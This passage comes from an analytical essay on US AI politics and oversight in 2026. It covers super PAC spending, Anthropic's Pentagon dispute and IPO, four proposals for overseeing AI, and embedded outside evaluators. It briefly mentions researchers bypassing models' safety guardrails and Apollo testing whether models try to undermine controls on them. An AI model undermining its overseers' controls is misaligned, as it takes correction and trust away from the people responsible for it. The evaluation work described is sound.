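| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
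| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

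These defeats don't prove that the money had no effect. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. The networks had also put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into competitive general-election races by late October, according to Sledge.

Money can achieve more in a primary for a safe seat, where few people vote and the winner is almost sure to enter Congress. In March, Leading the Future backed the winners of three such Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, spending at least $500,000 on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Lawmakers may also change their votes for fear that a super PAC will spend against them, which election results don't show.

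The crypto industry's experience suggests that such fear can fade. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She argues that its influence over Congress depended on looking unbeatable.

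Voters cannot always see who is paying, either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Wealth and the Pentagon dispute

Halpern's expectation about money came true on a larger scale than her figures suggested. She wrote that Anthropic was in talks to raise its valuation to $40 billion. Investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 44 times as much, at the close of its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

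A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, not money it can spend. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn and what they guess governments will allow. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and Smith links the fall to the election result. If she is right, investors believed that a Democratic Congress could still cost these companies a great deal.

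Even so, the companies could spend far more on politics than they have. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet planned to spend $670 billion on AI in 2026, according to figures in The New Republic. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent is about 0.01 per cent of that. The industry's poor results in November are therefore weak evidence of what it could achieve by spending more.

Anthropic is an awkward example for Halpern because it is not an ally of the administration. It had sought assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive military systems. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted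 the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The case shows that a government can punish one of the richest AI companies for refusing its terms. It also shows the limits of that punishment, since Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record less than two months after the appeal ruling.

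### Rule by whom?

The Pentagon dispute could count for or against Halpern, depending on what "tech autocracy" means. If it means rule by companies, the dispute counts against her, because the state prevailed on appeal. Some readers might see Anthropic as the would-be autocrat, a private company trying to tell an elected government how to use its weapons, while others will see a company refusing to help a government watch its own citizens. A law from Congress on military AI would settle the matter more democratically than a contract or a blacklist.

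If the term means rule by a government and its favoured companies, the dispute fits Halpern's forecast well. The administration consulted Andreessen Horowitz and penalised a company that funds the other side. Halpern's last sentences support this reading, since they describe the administration and its funders deciding together. But the alliance doesn't include the whole tech industry. According to The New Republic, nearly three-quarters of the industry's political spending was going to Republicans by late 2025, though Musk alone accounted for nearly half of the total. The rest was split roughly evenly between the parties.

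Accepting either meaning would make the forecast almost impossible to disprove, because a conflict between a company and the government would confirm it whichever side won. On the narrower reading, the forecast can be disproved, and the midterms are the best evidence against it so far. Despite the money behind the administration's party, voters took Congress away from it, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But Halpern set no date, and the companies' wealth has grown much faster than the laws that bind them.

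## Four proposals for overseeing AI without relying on the companies

Halpern does not expect Congress to regulate AI strictly or the companies to restrain themselves, so near the end of her essay in The New York Review of Books she considers four other ways to oversee the technology. Marcus and Rus suggest a new federal agency. Harding suggests an international body like ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, and Marcus suggests one like the international agencies for atomic energy and civil aviation. *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a law review article by the Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025), proposes licensing AI engineers.

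| Proposal | Who would write the rules | Who would enforce them | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI agency | The agency, within limits that Congress sets | The agency and the courts | Companies that build or sell AI |
| ICANN-style body | Engineers, companies, users and governments | Nobody, unless members sign contracts | Those who choose to join |
| Atomic-energy or aviation model | Member governments | Mainly national governments | Countries and, through them, companies |
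| Licence for engineers | A licensing board and professional associations | The board and the courts | Individual engineers |

### A federal agency and the Chevron doctrine

At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Altman asked for licences, Marcus told senators that the risks were numerous and the technology was moving fast, so they should consider "an agency whose full-time job is to do this". Halpern compares the idea to the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, but these agencies have different powers. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The Federal Trade Commission mostly acts after a company has deceived or harmed people. An AI agency could hold back a dangerous model if it had powers like the Food and Drug Administration's, but with powers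 like the Federal Trade Commission's it would usually act too late to prevent harm.

Halpern calls the agency "a fine idea" but thinks a Republican president would never create it. She expects that if a Democrat did, conservative judges would hamstring it, because the Supreme Court had just overturned the Chevron doctrine.

The doctrine takes its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. The law required permits for new "stationary sources" of pollution but did not say whether a source was a single smokestack or a whole factory. Under President Reagan, the Environmental Protection Agency chose the whole factory, which let companies add polluting equipment without a permit if they cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this choice and set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If Congress had not, the court accepted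 any reasonable answer from the agency, even if the judges would have read the law differently.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. They may consider the agency's view but need not follow it.

For an AI agency, much would now depend on how Congress wrote the law. Suppose Congress told the agency to test "high-risk" models without defining them, and the agency decided that the term included hiring software. A company could sue, and the judge would choose the best reading of "high-risk" without deferring to the agency. If Congress instead wrote that the agency "shall define high-risk models by regulation", a court would check only that the agency had stayed within the limits of that delegation and reasoned properly, because *Loper Bright* expressly allows Congress to delegate in this way.

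Halpern's claim is therefore too broad. The ruling is a serious problem for an agency relying on a vague law, but a much smaller one for an agency with explicit powers. Judges could still rule against an agency with explicit powers, because the Court also requires clear authority from Congress before an agency settles questions of vast economic importance. Congress would also have to vote to grant those powers.

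The doctrine didn't always favour stricter rules. Halpern quotes David Doniger, a lawyer for the environmental group that brought the 1984 case, who warned that the new ruling would weaken the government. But his side lost in 1984 because the courts had to accept the government's reading of the law, which suited industry. An AI agency run by friends of the industry would have had the same protection, and its critics would now have a better chance of defeating it in court.

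The closest thing to such an agency in late 2026 is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models if their developers agree. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the office harder for a president to close, but a standards office cannot keep a model off the market.

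Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for national-security assessments and ruled out mandatory licences before release. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for two of its models after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails. Mills describes this as the first direct use of US export controls on a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The department used powers it already had, so the government could restrain an AI company without a new agency, though only over exports.

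Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with Democratic support, would go further at home. It would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic backers, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and announced that the full text would follow (Targeted News Service). Halpern was right that no strong agency would appear under a Republican president, but she did not foresee a Republican sponsoring mandatory audits.

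### The ICANN model

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's shared directory, so that a web address leads to the same place wherever someone types it. It contracts with the companies that run endings such as .com, and it accredits the firms that sell names to the public. Committees of these companies, other businesses and internet users negotiate policies, governments give advice, and ICANN's board makes the final decision. The US government supervised part of this work until 2016.

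Harding hopes a similar community could agree on "rules of the road" for AI. Halpern objects that private companies own AI systems and that such a community would lack a government's power to enforce its rules.

ICANN does have some power, though. A firm that breaks its contract can lose its accreditation and, with it, the right to sell domain names directly. The threat works because everyone needs the same directory, and a website outside it is almost impossible to find. An AI body wouldn't gain this leverage by copying ICANN's committees, since a company can train and sell a model without joining anything, and the model will work just as well if every other developer follows different rules.

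Suppliers of advanced chips might provide that leverage by refusing to sell to companies that stayed outside. But chipmakers would lose money by refusing, so a government would probably have to order them to. The committees would also be open to regulatory capture. Negotiations can last for years, and large companies can pay people to attend every meeting while most members of the public cannot.

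Like Harding's idea, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security brings companies and governments together. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

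The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outsiders may test its models, so by signing, Microsoft moved only slightly closer to the audits in Suleyman's ten-step plan.

### The atomic-energy and aviation models

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare what they hold, and inspectors visit to count and measure it. If the numbers don't match, the agency cannot punish anyone, but its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

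The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for aircraft, pilots and airports, and audits how well countries apply them, but national authorities license the pilots and ground unsafe aircraft. If a country neglects its duties, others may restrict its airlines.

The nuclear model would be hard to apply to AI, because people can copy an AI model in minutes and send it across a border electronically. Inspectors could more easily count the large data centres where companies train the most powerful models. Inspectors have less to do under the aviation model, but it depends on competent national authorities, which is why Marcus says that "national AI governance" has to work first. Halpern quotes this condition without disputing it, and since she thinks US governance is failing, she has little reason to hope for an international body soon.

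The condition is sensible but too strict. The atomic agency began in 1957, when few countries had a nuclear industry to regulate, and many developed national rules later with its help. Several of the national rules Marcus wants already exist. The EU has its AI Act, and China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. The largest gap is in the United States, where the leading companies are based, and an international body that left those companies out would miss most of the risk.

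On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Unlike the Paris Call, his appeal sets a deadline, but a Secretary-General cannot make governments negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

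### Licensing the engineers

Under Sharma's proposal, engineers who build commercial AI would need a licence and a degree from an accredited university. They would have to follow codes of conduct and detailed technical guidelines, and a board could suspend or expel those who broke them. People harmed by an engineer's work could sue for malpractice, as patients can sue doctors.

Sharma begins with the hundreds of AI tools that developers built early in the Covid-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict the disease's spread. Reviews found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested them, yet some hospitals were already using such tools. She argues that a government would struggle to write technical rules that prevent such mistakes, because it cannot match the industry's pay or keep up with the research. Engineers know which shortcuts are dangerous, and a licence would give them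 a personal reason to refuse to take them.

Suppose an engineer works at a company that sells a chatbot to advise patients about their medicines. The profession's guidelines require a test for dangerous dosage errors before release. The test would take three weeks and a competitor is about to launch, so the engineer approves the release without it. The chatbot then tells a man to double his dose of a blood thinner, and he is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

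A colleague or the man's family complains to the licensing board. The board investigates and holds a formal hearing, where the engineer argues that another team was responsible for the medical data. This defence would probably fail, because Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to answer for the whole product. She takes this principle from the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer there had verbally approved a design change and assumed that someone else would check it. His professional society held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every part.

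The board could fine the chatbot's engineer, order them to take more training, or suspend or revoke their licence, and the engineer could appeal. The board would not need to prove that the missing test caused the bleeding, because skipping the test broke the guidelines.

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may find a practice careless even if everyone in the industry follows it, but in a malpractice case like the man's, the court relies on experts to say what the profession requires. Here the guideline makes that easy to establish. The man must also show that the test would probably have revealed the fault. Sharma suggests that standards could require engineers to record their decisions, much as doctors keep notes, so that the man could trace what went wrong. If he won, insurance would probably pay, and she expects employers to buy it. The same rules would protect an engineer who ran every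 required test but missed a fault that nobody could reasonably have found.

Ideally the engineer would have refused to approve the release, telling the manager that an engineer who approved it could lose their licence. The best argument for the scheme is that it gives employees some power over a company that the public cannot control. But the manager who set the deadline needs no licence, and the company could look for another engineer willing to approve the release. Sharma also exempts research and open-source work from licensing, so volunteers could publish a similar chatbot for free without answering to the board.

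In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he was not sure licensing them was feasible yet. A reader commented that doctors and lawyers work in view of the public and of colleagues who know them. AI engineers often work in secret and may never meet the people they harm, so complaints are less likely. They also work in only a few places, which could make licensing easier to start. States usually license professions, and a California licence alone would cover many of the engineers at leading companies.

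### Would a licence avoid bureaucracy?

Halpern says that the scheme "bypasses the tech companies", is "nimble" and does not require "a new government bureaucracy". The last claim is wrong, because a mandatory licence needs a law that forbids people to work without one and a public body to issue it, hear complaints and revoke it. Sharma writes that the federal government "can and should create an AI licensing body". She wants it to be generously funded, because state medical boards have too few staff to discipline doctors properly, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might enforce the standards. Halpern was writing before the article's final version came out in March 2025 and may have read a different wording, but any mandatory licence would still need some public authority.

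This weakens her reason for preferring it to an agency. A federal licensing board would depend on Congress for its powers, and companies could challenge its rules before the same judges. The executive order rejects mandatory licences only for models, but an administration that opposes those would be unlikely to welcome licences for engineers.

The scheme wouldn't be especially nimble either. Sharma's example of a good professional standard is the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. She admits that turning AI engineering into a profession could take years. Once a board existed, though, it could update its guidelines faster than Congress could amend a law, which is probably what Halpern had in mind.

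The companies could still influence licensing, because many of the experts on the board would work for them or hope to. Doctors have used medical boards to limit competition, so Sharma proposes including members of the public and as many non-practising engineers as practising ones. That is a sensible safeguard, but it is needed because licensing, like an agency, is open to regulatory capture.

The former Facebook researcher David Evan Harris mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. TIME's opinion article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* takes up only the oath, proposing a "Hinton Oath" that engineers would recite as new doctors do. Such an oath is another voluntary rule unless a board can take away the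 licences of engineers who break it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most intrusive outside oversight in late 2026 came from agreements Halpern did not discuss. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

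Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large US banks. Bank examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR cannot order the company to do anything. But METR publishes its conclusions, while bank examiners' reports are usually confidential.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible given the subject. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and listed what it could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement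 of it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Altman pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for agreeing the scope of the work, settling disputes and delaying publication, and OpenAI can redact confidential information. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

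Apollo sent six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. It insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to allow a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

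Halpern's test of comparing what companies say with what they do works well here. Evaluators who can publish their complaints can embarrass a company that breaks its promises, which is more than most voluntary rules achieve. But the companies still choose which evaluators to admit and what to show them, and no public authority can stop a release because of the evaluators' findings. The audits in the FRONTIER Act would at least require companies to have an evaluator.

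### Excusing Congress

Every proposal with real power to punish needs a legislature to act, so Halpern's explanation of Congress's failure to act matters. In May 2023 she wrote a New Yorker article headlined "Congress Really Wants to Regulate AI, but No One Seems to Know How". Truthdig's *Media Refuses to Hold Lawmakers Accountable on AI Regulation* (2023) cites this headline as an example of journalism that excuses lawmakers by portraying them as helpless. It does not discuss Halpern's article beyond the headline.

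Truthdig argues that regulating AI is mostly a moral choice and that lawmakers can judge what a policing algorithm does to people without knowing how to build one. The EU drafted an AI law even though it is not run by computer scientists. Congress took more than 50 years to control railway prices, probably not because steam engines were hard to understand. The critique points to lawmakers' financial interests, citing a New York Times investigation that found 97 members of Congress with shares in companies that their committees could affect. Three of those it names belonged to the House AI Caucus.

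Most of this criticism does not apply to the 2024 essay. Halpern now blames donors, lobbying and "congressional dithering" instead of suggesting that lawmakers lack knowledge. She also notes that many of the AI bills before Congress proposed only non-binding guidance. She doesn't mention the shareholdings, which would have strengthened her argument.

One part of the criticism still applies. Halpern writes that the United States does not have a "functional government", as if this were a fixed condition. She identifies investors to blame but names no member of Congress who blocked or weakened a bill. Yet Congress could act when its members wanted to. Within nine months of her essay, it had passed the Take It Down Act, and the Senate had refused almost unanimously to block state AI laws.
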